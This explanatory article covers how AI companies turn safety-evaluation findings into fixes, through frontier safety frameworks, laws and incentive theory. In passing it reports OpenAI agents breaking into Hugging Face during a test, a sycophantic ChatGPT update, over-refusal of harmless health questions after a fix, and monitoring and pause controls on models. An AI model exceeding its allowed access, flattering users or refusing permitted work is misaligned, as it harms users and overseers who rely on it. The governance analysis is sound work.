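# Safety evaluation teams and the product teams that must act on their findings

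## How a safety finding becomes a change to an AI system

Companies that build AI systems, such as chat assistants, test them for harmful behaviour before and after release. This work is usually called safety evaluation. It includes standard sets of questions that testers put to every new version, simulated conversations with different kinds of user, and red teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system misbehave. For a test result to have any effect, somebody has to change the system or its release plan, and at larger companies that person usually works in a different group from the tester.

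The evaluation team tests the system. The product team is the engineers and managers who train, change and release it, though at a big company they may be spread across several departments that rarely meet. A decision-maker above both teams, either a person or a committee, can release the system, delay it or cancel it. At Google DeepMind, a Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google's *Progress Report* (2026). Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for severe risks, an advisory group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

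Computer security has an older version of this division of labour, which Sinha, Grimes and colleagues describe in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025). The red team must demonstrate the flaw and argue fairly for the risk it poses, and the organisation that owns the system must develop and install the remedy with the red team's help. Sinha and colleagues argue that AI red teams often work without such an explicit agreement.

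### Why companies separate testing from building

Part of the reason for separating testers from developers is technical. If the engineers who train a model can see the test questions, they can train it, on purpose or by accident, to do well on those questions and no better on others, a problem known as overfitting. Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes "arms-length" tests, which a group separate from the developers runs to inform the release decision. The developers receive the high-level findings but never the questions. *Gemini* (2023) describes much the same arrangement, as well as outside specialists whose job was to find blind spots. Developers still test their own work. Google's guidance for developers distinguishes "development evaluations", which track a model against its launch criteria during training, from "assurance evaluations", which people outside the development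 team carry out at milestones.

A manager who has promised a launch date has an incentive to interpret an ambiguous result favourably. An assurance function, a group that checks and reports on others' work, shows the same result to someone who made no such promise. Corporate auditors have formalised this idea as the three lines model.

Separating the evaluation team from the product team keeps the test valid, but it also means the product team doesn't get some of the detail it would need to fix the fault.

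### An invented finding, two weeks before launch

In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a company plans to launch a new assistant in two weeks. Its evaluation team runs 500 simulated long conversations, and in 20 of them (4%) the assistant eventually gives unsafe advice. For example, it tells a user with worsening chest pain to rest and wait until morning. In short conversations, the same model tells that user to see a doctor.

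Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who do or manage red teaming. Eleven described testing that began only after the software existed, and four described testing just before public release.

The evaluation team first records the finding, which is a safety problem documented with evidence and usually a severity rating. The evidence includes the model version, what the simulated user wrote, how the model responded, and how often the problem occurred. The process can stall here if an evaluator mentions the problem in a meeting but files nothing, because the product team then has nothing to act on. The separation just described between evaluators and builders can also cause delay. The engineers ask for the 20 transcripts, and the evaluators hesitate because they can't reuse a test that the builders have seen. A sensible compromise is to hand over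 some transcripts and write new conversations for the retest, but that takes days.

Next, somebody has to rate the severity. With 20 failures in 500 trials, the true rate plausibly lies between 2.6% and 6.1%. If the assistant will hold 100,000 long conversations a day, a 4% rate means it will give unsafe advice in 4,000 of them. The product manager can answer that simulated users are more persistent than real ones and that most people leave after five messages. Both sides may be right, and the argument can easily last a week.

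They argue over the rating because a launch-blocking test or finding stops a release until the company resolves it or formally waives it, while other results only go into a chart. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the company's tests for deception and invented facts had mostly tracked progress and had not directly blocked launches. The chest-pain finding can therefore also stall if the people who wrote the list of blocking tests, perhaps a year earlier, never thought of long conversations.

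### Kinds of fix, and who controls them

The finding then needs an owner, and the right owner depends on the kind of fix. A fix is a change to the model, its safeguards or its release plan that addresses the finding and passes a retest. Companies divide control over these differently, but the owner is usually the team with the tools to make the change.

| Kind of fix | What changes | Who usually controls it | Speed and main weakness |
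|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | The model itself, through new examples or rewards | The team that trains the model | Slow; can disturb other behaviour, so many tests must run again |
| Filters | A separate program that blocks or redirects risky messages | The team that deploys the model, or a safeguards team | Fairly quick; misses some harm and blocks some harmless messages |
| Changed instructions | The system prompt, a standing text that the model reads with every conversation | The team that runs the application | Very quick; the model may not follow it reliably |
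| Limited release | Which users, countries or features get the system | Product managers, with the decision-maker's consent | Quick; the fault remains for everyone who has access |
| Delay | The launch date | The decision-maker | Immediate; buys time and repairs nothing |

Most companies combine several of these measures. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) lists training on examples of correct refusals, a fixed system prompt that restates the safety policy, and filters on what users type. Google uses similar layers and also releases products in phases, so that it has time to check other languages and regions. Some measures can be much faster than others. When an update in April 2025 made ChatGPT flatter its users, OpenAI changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night. It began restoring the previous model on Monday and needed about 24 hours to finish. Retraining would have taken longer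 still. Companies can also delay a release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) names GPT‑6.1 Astra as a model the company held back to meet its safety standards.

A small code change can often fix an ordinary software bug, but some findings about AI systems have no complete fix. Sinha and colleagues give the example of adversarial examples, slightly altered images that fool an image classifier, which researchers have studied for over a decade with little progress. For such flaws, Sinha and colleagues recommend surrounding the model with layers of defence that make an attack harder, so a fix may only make the failure rarer.

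At the invented company, the finding goes to the training team, whose engineers correctly say that retraining will take three weeks and that a filter would be faster. The safeguards team says, also correctly, that its filter checks one message at a time and cannot detect advice that gets worse over forty messages. The application team could add an instruction, but it doubts that the model will still follow it late in a conversation, when the problem occurs. All three teams are now following the finding and none has refused to act, but none is responsible for fixing the problem.

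The evaluation team can escalate an unresolved finding to someone with more authority, inside or outside the company. Suppose that on day six a vice-president makes the application team responsible for the finding. That team writes an instruction that the system repeats every ten messages, and the safeguards team agrees to let its filter read the last twenty messages together. The two teams' managers can still stall the fix by giving other launch work higher priority.

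### Retest and decision

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that organisations track each issue, rank it by risk, mitigate it and verify that the fix brings no new problems. Without these steps, the paper argues, red teaming is only for show. To claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1%, the evaluators need about 300 new conversations without a failure. In the invented retest, they run 500 and find 6 failures, a rate of 1.2%. They also find that the assistant now refuses 9% of harmless health questions, up from 3%.

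This stage can stall if the evaluation team has no spare staff or the product team keeps changing the model, since each change makes the last result a little less relevant. Small differences between the tested and released versions are fairly common. For example, xAI ran its tests on a "near-final" version of Grok 4 Fast.

The fault is now smaller but still there. In a template safety framework from METR (2025), an independent evaluator of AI systems, the company compares its test results with risk tiers set in advance and judges the fixes against the measured risk. If the company decided beforehand that anything under 2% may ship, the decision is easy. If it set no limit, the decision-maker can postpone the launch, restrict it to short conversations, or sign a risk acceptance, which is a recorded decision by a named person to release with a known problem unfixed. A good risk acceptance also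 sets a date to review the problem.

The decision-maker can also stall by not answering. If a launch goes ahead unless somebody stops it, not answering has the same effect as accepting the risk, but nobody has formally accepted it. OpenAI now has the opposite default for its frontier models, at least on paper: a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to staff use, and another before public release.

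### The arithmetic of hand-offs

The invented finding passed through six stages (recording, rating, ownership, fix, retest, decision), with five hand-offs between them. If each hand-off succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, about 59 of 100 findings reach a decision (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59). The other 41 do not, even though everyone involved has a 90% success rate. For 90 of the 100 to reach a decision, each hand-off would have to succeed about 98% of the time.

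Political scientists call this calculation the Pressman–Wildavsky model. It multiplies the probabilities of successive approvals, which makes any federal programme look unlikely to succeed. In *Improbable Implementation*, Alexander (1989) found that the result depends on the model's assumptions, that the probabilities have no empirical basis, and that the model fits only one special case of how organisations carry out decisions. The same criticisms apply to the 59% here, which illustrates a mechanism and is not an estimate for any real company.

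If a finding must pass through five independent hand-offs that each succeed 90% of the time, about 59% of findings end in a fix. Allowing one second try at each failed hand-off, with the same odds, raises the success rate to 99% per step and 95% overall. But second tries need time. If each hand-off takes two days, the five of them fill all ten working days in a two-week period. It is also doubtful that the steps are independent. Suppose half the findings are alarming and pass each step 99% of the time, while the less alarming half pass 81% of the time. The average per step is still 90%, but 65% of findings get through, made up of 95% of the alarming ones and 35% of the rest. That would be a good result if the more alarming findings were also the more dangerous ones. When nobody knows how to repair a fault, the repair itself is the step most likely to fail. If that step has a 50% chance of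 success and the other four have 90%, about a third of findings end in a fix.

### What the evidence has to settle

If a problem reported in one of the 41 lost findings later hurts somebody, the company will want to know who was responsible. It may ask the evaluators, who could not change the model, or the application engineer named in the owner field, who could not retrain it. Both would face accountability without control, which means being answerable for an outcome that one lacks the authority or means to change. A tester interviewed by Ren and colleagues described a real case in which his team broke into the back end of a weather-forecasting system. The defence team was responsible for closing such holes but could not close this one because the flaw was in the architecture.

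A single named owner for a fix is easy to follow up with but may lack the tools to make it, and the team with the tools may have other priorities. Some organisations in the same interviews let one person both attack the system and work out where to repair it. This removes a hand-off but makes the evaluation much less independent.

Whether evaluators should be able to stop a release is hard to settle by reasoning alone. Without that power, they depend on a decision-maker who may care more about the launch date than about their finding. But giving it to them means any severity rating could block a release, which shifts the pressure from the decision-maker to the person assigning the rating.

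One of the interviewees said that red teamers who know how a model was trained look for bugs related to that training and become less inventive. Outside evaluators have the opposite problem of knowing too little. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would work as "embedded assessors". Critics quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected that the assessors could not see the company's internal chat and that at least one organisation was limited in which employees it could freely talk to. Employees "tell you what you're missing", said Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to others and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

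Deadlines and rewards might matter more than the rest of this process, or they might only change the paperwork. A rule that teams must close serious findings within 30 days could speed up repairs, but it could also lead teams to close tickets faster by lowering severity ratings or accepting risks hastily. Both outcomes look the same in a company's statistics unless somebody retests the system. Rewards have a similar weakness, since evaluators paid per finding have reason to file many small ones, and a product manager whose bonus depends on the launch date has reason to hope for few.

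## What company frameworks and laws say about who decides and who fixes

Frontier safety frameworks are public documents in which AI companies set out how they will test their most capable models for extreme risks and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an early comparison of three companies' policies, found that they included conditions for halting development or deployment when a developer's safeguards were too weak. All three companies also said they intended to explore oversight by boards or outside parties. Later frameworks are fairly exact about who approves a release but remain vague about who fixes any faults.

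These frameworks also cover only a small part of what evaluation teams test. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, issued in April 2025, tracks three dangers: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own development. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A second OpenAI document, written for regulators, sets a lower threshold of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The chest-pain advice at the invented company would probably meet neither definition. OpenAI says its wider safety work also addresses lesser harms, but the published decision process does not govern that work.

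### OpenAI's chain of decision

OpenAI published the first version of this chain in December 2023. According to The Straits Times's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse CEO decisions*, a "preparedness" team would test unreleased models and send a monthly report to a new advisory group. That group would send recommendations to the chief executive and the board. Executives would decide, and the board could reverse their decisions. The preparedness team would also make changes to reduce the dangers it found and measure whether they worked, so the team that did the testing would also do some of the repair. In 2024 the board's Safety and Security Committee became an independent oversight body that could, with the full board, delay a release until safety concerns were resolved, according to Quartz's *OpenAI's new safety committee has some suggestions*.

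Under version 2, every covered model first goes through automated tests. Staff compile the results in a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders from several departments. The group can decide whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or ask for a deeper study, such as red teaming by experts. For a model that has crossed a threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report. It lists the ways the harm could happen, matches each with safeguards, and gives evidence of how well they work and how much risk remains.

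The advisory group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones or a more limited release. OpenAI says the group will try to keep its requests as targeted and "non-disruptive" as possible.

The group cannot block anything. The chief executive or a designee makes every final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The same person appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. Under the framework, leadership can also decide without the group, which has no power to "filibuster". A slow committee therefore can't hold up a launch by failing to answer, but a group with serious doubts has to persuade the person who appointed it, possibly as a launch date approaches.

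The board committee sits above the chief executive. It gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and demand reports. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course. Quartz reported that leaders must brief the committee on safety evaluations of major releases, but the framework sets no date for these briefings and does not require the committee's consent. A reversal therefore depends on the board learning of a problem early enough and in enough detail to overrule management.

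The framework says much less about repair. Leadership must provide resources for implementing the framework, including more work on safeguards where necessary. But OpenAI doesn't name a team or manager who must build the safeguards the advisory group requests, or set a deadline. An appendix lists the time needed to patch a newly discovered jailbreak (a way around a model's refusals) as one possible measure of a safeguard's quality, but sets no target time.

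The framework sets no deadline for repairs, but a model with "High" capability may not be released until its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk, so whoever wants to launch it has a reason to get the repair done. That condition no longer helps after launch. If OpenAI then finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working as expected, it promises to check the information and review whether its safeguards are sufficient, again without a time limit.

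If another developer releases a comparably dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may also relax its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

### How other companies divide the work

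The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, whose job is to make sure the company carries out the policy, decide whether to deploy a model. Before deploying it, they must share their decision and the supporting reports with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that elects part of the board. Anthropic has since revised the policy. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case for a model that reaches a critical capability level, and a corporate governance body must find the case adequate before general release.

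| Company | Who tests and advises | Who decides | Who can overrule or must know | Who makes the fix, and by when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 framework | Staff write the reports; the Safety Advisory Group recommends | The chief executive or a designated person | The board may reverse; its safety committee reviews | Leadership funds safeguards; no named owner or deadline |
| Anthropic, 2025 policy | Staff write the reports, with internal and outside comment | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Trust receive the decision before deployment | The officer oversees the policy; no fixed number of days for a repair |
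| Google DeepMind, 2025 framework | Staff prepare the safety case | A corporate governance body judges the case; a Launch Review forum approves releases | No board role set out | No named owner or deadline |

Anthropic's version has an advantage for evaluators because one of the two deciders, the officer, is responsible for the safety policy rather than a product. But the officer is still an employee, and the policy does not specify in detail what happens if the two disagree.

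xAI's Risk Management Framework (2025) comes closer to naming an owner. It provides for risk owners, people assigned to reduce a particular danger such as cyberattacks. A risk owner can chase a repair, which is useful when three teams each have a good reason to leave it to another. Whether the owner can order engineers to retrain a model is a separate matter, and without that authority the post would be a clear case of accountability without control.

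Researchers at the University of Oxford and SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, looked for such gaps using three safety methods from aviation, nuclear power and chemical plants. They applied the methods to a generic developer pieced together from public disclosures by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), they found several powers with no person or team publicly attached, including the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. They also found a named role that can approve temporary use of a model before an audit finishes, but none that would withdraw the approval. Somebody inside each company may hold these powers, and an evaluator there would presumably know who, but an outsider could not check whether a finding had reached the right person.

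### OpenAI's changes in 2026

In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document for regulators. OpenAI (2026) said in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation and that the new document applied relevant parts of it to legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new document has a firmer rule on residual risk, the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. If that risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI will not deploy the model unless further measures reduce it sufficiently. If the risk is acceptable, the company records why, including foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold.

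That last requirement could help an evaluation team. If the written justification for a chatbot relies on a filter catching 95% of dangerous requests, and the filter catches 70% in a later test, the evaluators can point to an assumption the company itself recorded instead of reopening the whole argument about severity. For models under the EU's AI Act, OpenAI also promises to update its published report, as appropriate, when it has reasonable grounds to think the basis for accepting the risk has been materially undermined.

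The document also describes how response teams contain an incident, look for its root cause and then take steps toward longer-term solutions. They may hold a retrospective "if needed" to address open action items. Again, the document sets no deadline for closing those items.

In August, after OpenAI agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, the company announced that it would change its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates back to 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also cited, as a reason for the change, preliminary evidence that its upcoming model Astra might meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, the highest in the framework. Under version 2, OpenAI was to halt further development at that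 level until it had specified adequate safeguards. In August it allowed some Astra training and testing to continue under its strictest security controls while other work stayed paused. The announcement did not say whether those controls met version 2's Critical standard.

The August announcement did contain a deadline. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. Unresolved doubt is therefore enough to stop the activity, though it would not stop a launch that goes ahead by default.

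The 30 minutes apply to stopping a process, and the repair can take much longer. But if the pause lasts until the repair is finished, the delay falls on the people who want to continue. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, described this effect in Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*. As long as it takes to meet the requirements, she said, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads." Under such a rule, evaluators don't have to send reminders. But the rule takes a lot of resources, and OpenAI estimated that monitoring alone adds roughly 20% to the computing power that the monitored models use.

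In the same month, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had broken up its Preparedness team and given responsibility for areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team. It told TNW for *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) that research leaders for each area all reported to its head of safety. If evaluators now sit inside existing teams, they may have given up some independence to be closer to the engineers who fix problems.

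#### Safety cases and the September guidelines

A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. Requiring a safety case shifts the burden of proof from the evaluation team to the product team. If a company has only a list of blocking tests, an evaluator who worries about something outside the list must demonstrate the danger. With a safety case, the product team must show why the danger is small, and a missing test is a visible gap in its argument.

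On 28 September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines that called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of AI capability brings behaviour that is hard to predict.

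The guidelines distribute power differently from the Preparedness Framework. Several senior managers review the safety case, and each should be able to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. The reviewers include the research lead or a research vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. With a veto, the head of safety can stop a run, whereas an advisory group could only recommend against it.

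The value of several vetoes depends on how independent they are. If three managers would each independently stop a badly prepared run half the time, at least one would stop it in seven cases out of eight (1 − 0.5³ = 0.875). If all three rely on the same safety case and the same conversation, the figure could stay close to one half. Extra vetoes also stop more good runs. If each manager independently rejected 10% of sound runs, the three together would reject about 27%.

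The September guidelines also link safety to how a company rewards its staff, which is rare in published rules. IT之家 reported that, under the guidelines, the managers in charge of a training run should answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and their performance reviews should take both into account. The rule therefore makes people who can change the system accountable. It does not specify how much a poor safety case should count against a manager who trains an excellent model on time, or whether an evaluator who finds an awkward problem should get credit for it.

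The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to a model's use inside the company or its public release. The rule on performance reviews would therefore not cover a product manager deciding whether to ship a new assistant. The guidelines also propose tamper-proof records of what AI agents do, which would make it harder to dispute later whether a problem occurred.

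The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomed the list and its provision for recorded dissent, but wanted the board and technical staff to have vetoes as well, so that no single level of management would hold all the power. He also doubted that completing every item would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, because he worried that a list covers only the dangers its authors thought of.

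#### The November stages

On 18 November, OpenAI described two safety reviews, one before staff use and one before public release. Both cover the model and its safeguards. The first review lets evaluators raise findings before employees start to depend on the model, when a change disrupts fewer people. The company also described a central control that can stop a research job's further output within 35 seconds of an order, as IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't built its own off switch.

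Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews the reports for each covered deployment. In a November blog post, OpenAI described the process more loosely, writing that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the group and overseen by the board committee. The difference may only be wording. If it reflects practice, however, somebody below the advisory group now decides which cases the group sees, and an evaluator would need to know who that is.

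### What the law adds

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) goes furthest in prescribing how a company should divide responsibility. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they meet the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Signatories must assign oversight of severe risks to a supervisory body, such as a board committee, and ownership of those risks to executives and the managers under them. Another executive, who does not also run research or product development, supports and monitors the work, and an internal audit function or outside assessor provides assurance. The Code also asks companies to give staff who assess risks enough independence to avoid bias, and to set incentives that discourage excessive risk-taking, though it does not prescribe a bonus formula.

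OpenAI's public response to the Code names the companies responsible but does not name individual managers. In the governance framework, OpenAI makes OpenAI Ireland Limited responsible for compliance with the Code and has that company's board oversee the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California. The details of deployment decisions are in the appendix on the advisory group and the chief executive. The published document summarizes the framework that the Code requires, so the full version may identify individual managers.

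The Code comes close to imposing a duty to fix. A signatory that finds a model's risk unacceptable must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model, or take other suitable measures, and then assess the risk again. The company still makes the first judgement about whether the risk is acceptable.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) relies mainly on publication. Large developers must publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. They must also assess catastrophic risk from their own internal use of models and send the state summaries, by default every three months. Help Net Security reported that the Oxford and SaferAI researchers found no publicly named owner for the assessment or the summaries.

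SB 53 also requires a large developer to follow the framework it has published, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. A company can therefore break the law by deploying a model that exceeds the risk level set in its framework, but a slow repair doesn't violate this requirement if the framework sets no deadline for repairs. Because a precise framework creates more legal risk than a vague one, developers have an unfortunate incentive to be vague.

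A company can also change its promises. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, and several other executives may propose changes to the governance framework, while the legal department oversees the process. Material changes go to the board committee and the Irish company's board "for oversight". OpenAI publishes the changes and its reasons within 30 days of the update. It also reassesses the framework at least once a year. If it finds it has departed from the EU Code, it will draft and carry out a remediation plan to fix the company's procedures, which is separate from fixing a model.

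For an individual evaluator, SB 53's whistleblower rules may matter more than the reports it requires. The rules protect employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, including many members of evaluation teams. These employees can report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues with power to investigate, and the employer may not retaliate. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who reported the concern every month, and inform officers and directors at least every quarter. A company could meet these deadlines without fixing the problem. The protection also covers only catastrophic dangers and violations of the act, so an ordinary finding about bad medical advice would usually fall outside it.

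New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks, and it shortens the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its written rules, which readers of a published framework can't, but an annual audit comes too late to help with a finding made two weeks before a launch.

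Beyond these statutes, OpenAI is constrained by commitments about its safety and security decisions that state attorneys general obtained when it restructured. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that OpenAI's non-profit parent kept full control over only these decisions, and must therefore answer for how the Hugging Face attack was handled. If the group is right, a director who hears of an unresolved finding has more than a commercial interest in pursuing it.

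### Grading the frameworks and checking the fixes

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, December 2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered risk identification, risk analysis, risk treatment and governance, which includes decision rules and oversight. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion from the other eleven would have scored only 52%, which means that much of what the researchers looked for appeared in no framework. Widespread gaps included the lack of quantitative limits on acceptable risk and of thresholds for pausing development. The decision on the invented finding depended on whether such a limit existed.

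The grades measure companies' written commitments, not their conduct, so a company that wrote an excellent document and ignored it would still score well.

Test results can provide a more direct check. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) propose that companies disclose results from before and after they add safeguards. They found that companies rarely evaluated both versions, and argued that either result alone can mislead. At the invented company, the assistant gave unsafe advice in 4% of long conversations before the fix and in 1.2% afterwards. A reader who sees only the 1.2% can't tell whether the product team fixed anything or the model was always that safe, while one who sees only the 4% may think the company released the model without improving it. Both figures together show that somebody acted on the finding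 and roughly how much it helped.

The two results must come from suitable tests. Suppose evaluators ask a model 100 questions about making a dangerous pathogen and it answers 60 correctly. The product team then trains it to refuse, and it answers none. The knowledge is still in the model, and an attacker who finds a jailbreak may get most of the 60 answers back. In version 2 of its framework, OpenAI stopped rerunning capability tests on the safeguarded model, calling the method "flawed", and now assesses each safeguard's effectiveness separately. A useful pair of results would therefore include how well the safeguarded model resists people trying to break it. It should also report side effects, such as how many more harmless questions the model refuses, since a model that refuses everything would have a perfect safety score.

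OpenAI promises to publish its capability test results and its reasoning for major deployments, along with information about the safeguards for models beyond the High threshold. It may summarise or redact this material to protect safety or intellectual property. Even complete test results from before and after a repair would not show how long the repair took, who resisted it or which findings never reached the report.

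### Whether companies follow their own rules

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets employees request a summary of a model's test results and the advisory group's recommendation. Any employee can also report a suspected violation, which the company promises to track and investigate. These rules give evaluators several ways to find out what happened to a finding, but they don't show whether employees use these options or what happens to those who do.

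Two OpenAI employees emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time, according to a New York Times report in DT Next, *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The employees said no additional security protocols followed. OpenAI's spokesman said the company takes security concerns seriously and has internal channels for reporting them. The Preparedness Framework was in force throughout, but outsiders could not have learned about the exchange from it.

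The outside assessors whom OpenAI admitted in November may be able to check more. But Boise State Public Radio reported that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts the assessors from Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An evaluator who is not on the list therefore cannot discuss a stalled finding with them privately.

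## Theories of separating testing from control

Economists, accountants and sociologists have theories that bear on why a competent product manager would leave a known fault in place, and why an evaluator might demand a delay that does more harm than good. Published rules determine who may decide, but they don't explain this behavior. Most of the theories were developed for factories, banks and sales forces, and some fit AI companies better than others.

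### Rewards and tasks that are hard to measure

Critics of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores argue that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) generalises this concern in a model of jobs with several tasks. It also describes a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 passed her pupils answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating. Similarly, developers who train a model on leaked test questions raise its score without improving its behaviour.

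In the simplest version of the model, an employee divides effort between two tasks. The employer can measure the first task, with some error, but cannot measure the second at all. It pays a fixed salary plus a bonus at rate α for measured performance. As long as the employee still does some of both tasks, the best bonus rate is

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) ÷ (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))

B₁ and B₂ are what the employer gains from a little more effort on each task. C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how fast each task gets harder for the employee as they do more of it, and C₁₂ measures how much harder each task gets when the other takes up more time. The denominator shrinks the bonus if the measurement is noisy (σ²) and the employee dislikes risk (r).

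Suppose the measurement is perfect, so only the first bracket matters, and B₁ is 10. If the two tasks don't compete for time, C₁₂ is zero and the best bonus rate is 10. If C₁₂/C₂₂ is one half and B₂ is 8, the best rate falls to 6. If B₂ is 20 instead, the rate falls to zero, and the employer should pay a plain salary even though it can measure the first task perfectly and wants it done.

It is easy to measure whether a product team launches on time, but very hard to credit anyone for harm that never happened. Bonuses or promotions tied to launching therefore draw effort away from repairs. The employer can pay for repairs directly or weaken the reward for launching. Weakening the launch reward is often more practical because it doesn't require measuring avoided harm.

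#### A fix that the company wants and the team does not

Suppose a one-week fix costs $3 million in delay and removes a 5% chance of a $100 million harm. The expected harm is $5 million, so the company gains $2 million by fixing the fault. The product team's bonuses depend on the launch date, so it bears the whole cost of the delay. It bears only a tenth of the harm, which would come later and fall mostly on other departments. For the team, the fix costs $3 million and saves $500,000, so the team prefers to ship without it. The team would still prefer to ship at any chance of harm below 30%.

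The company could change the team's mind by making it bear more than 60% of the harm. It could also reduce the team's share of the loss from delay to less than a sixth, for example by moving the launch target whenever a serious finding needs a repair. Moving the target is easier because the company can do it today, whereas it can't make the team bear the harm of a disaster until one has happened.

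The company's calculation may be biased in the same way. If users and the public would bear half of the $100 million, the company saves only $2.5 million by spending $3 million, so it too would rather ship. Internal bonuses can't correct this bias, but fines and lawsuits might.

Letting the evaluation team decide produces the opposite error. Suppose another fault has a 1% chance of causing the same harm, and the fix again takes a week. The expected harm is $1 million, so the company would lose $2 million by waiting. But the evaluators gain nothing from a launch and may be blamed if a fault they let through hurts somebody, so they would prefer the delay for any expected harm above zero.

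With these numbers, if the product team decides, it chooses wrongly whenever the expected harm is between $3 million and $30 million. If the evaluators decide, they choose wrongly whenever it is below $3 million. The product team's mistakes are larger, but the evaluators' could easily be more frequent, since most findings at most companies are presumably minor. A decision-maker who is accountable for both the delay and the harm avoids both biases, but has to rely on estimates from two teams that each have a reason to skew them.

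#### Dividing the jobs

Holmstrom and Milgrom also used their model to study how an employer should group tasks into jobs. They found that each task should have one responsible person, because rewarding two people for the same task makes both people's pay depend on chance errors in measuring it. Easily measured tasks should be grouped in one job with strong incentives, and hard-to-measure tasks in another with weaker ones. This supports giving safety testing to evaluators on a steady salary while product managers keep their launch bonuses.

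The main weakness, which Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledge, is that employers can't always divide work this way. A factory worker who produces goods also determines their quality, and can always work faster by taking less care. Similarly, an engineer who chooses training examples for a model affects both its usefulness and its safety. A company can move the testing to another team, but much of the work that makes the model safe stays with people whose bonuses depend on the launch.

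### Judging people on what they cannot control

The controllability principle in management accounting holds that a company should judge managers only on results they directly control. Under this principle, a company would judge evaluators on whether their tests cover the likely dangers, whether their results are reliable and how quickly they report, but not on how many faults remain at launch. Likewise, an application engineer who cannot retrain the model would not be responsible for a fault that only retraining can remove.

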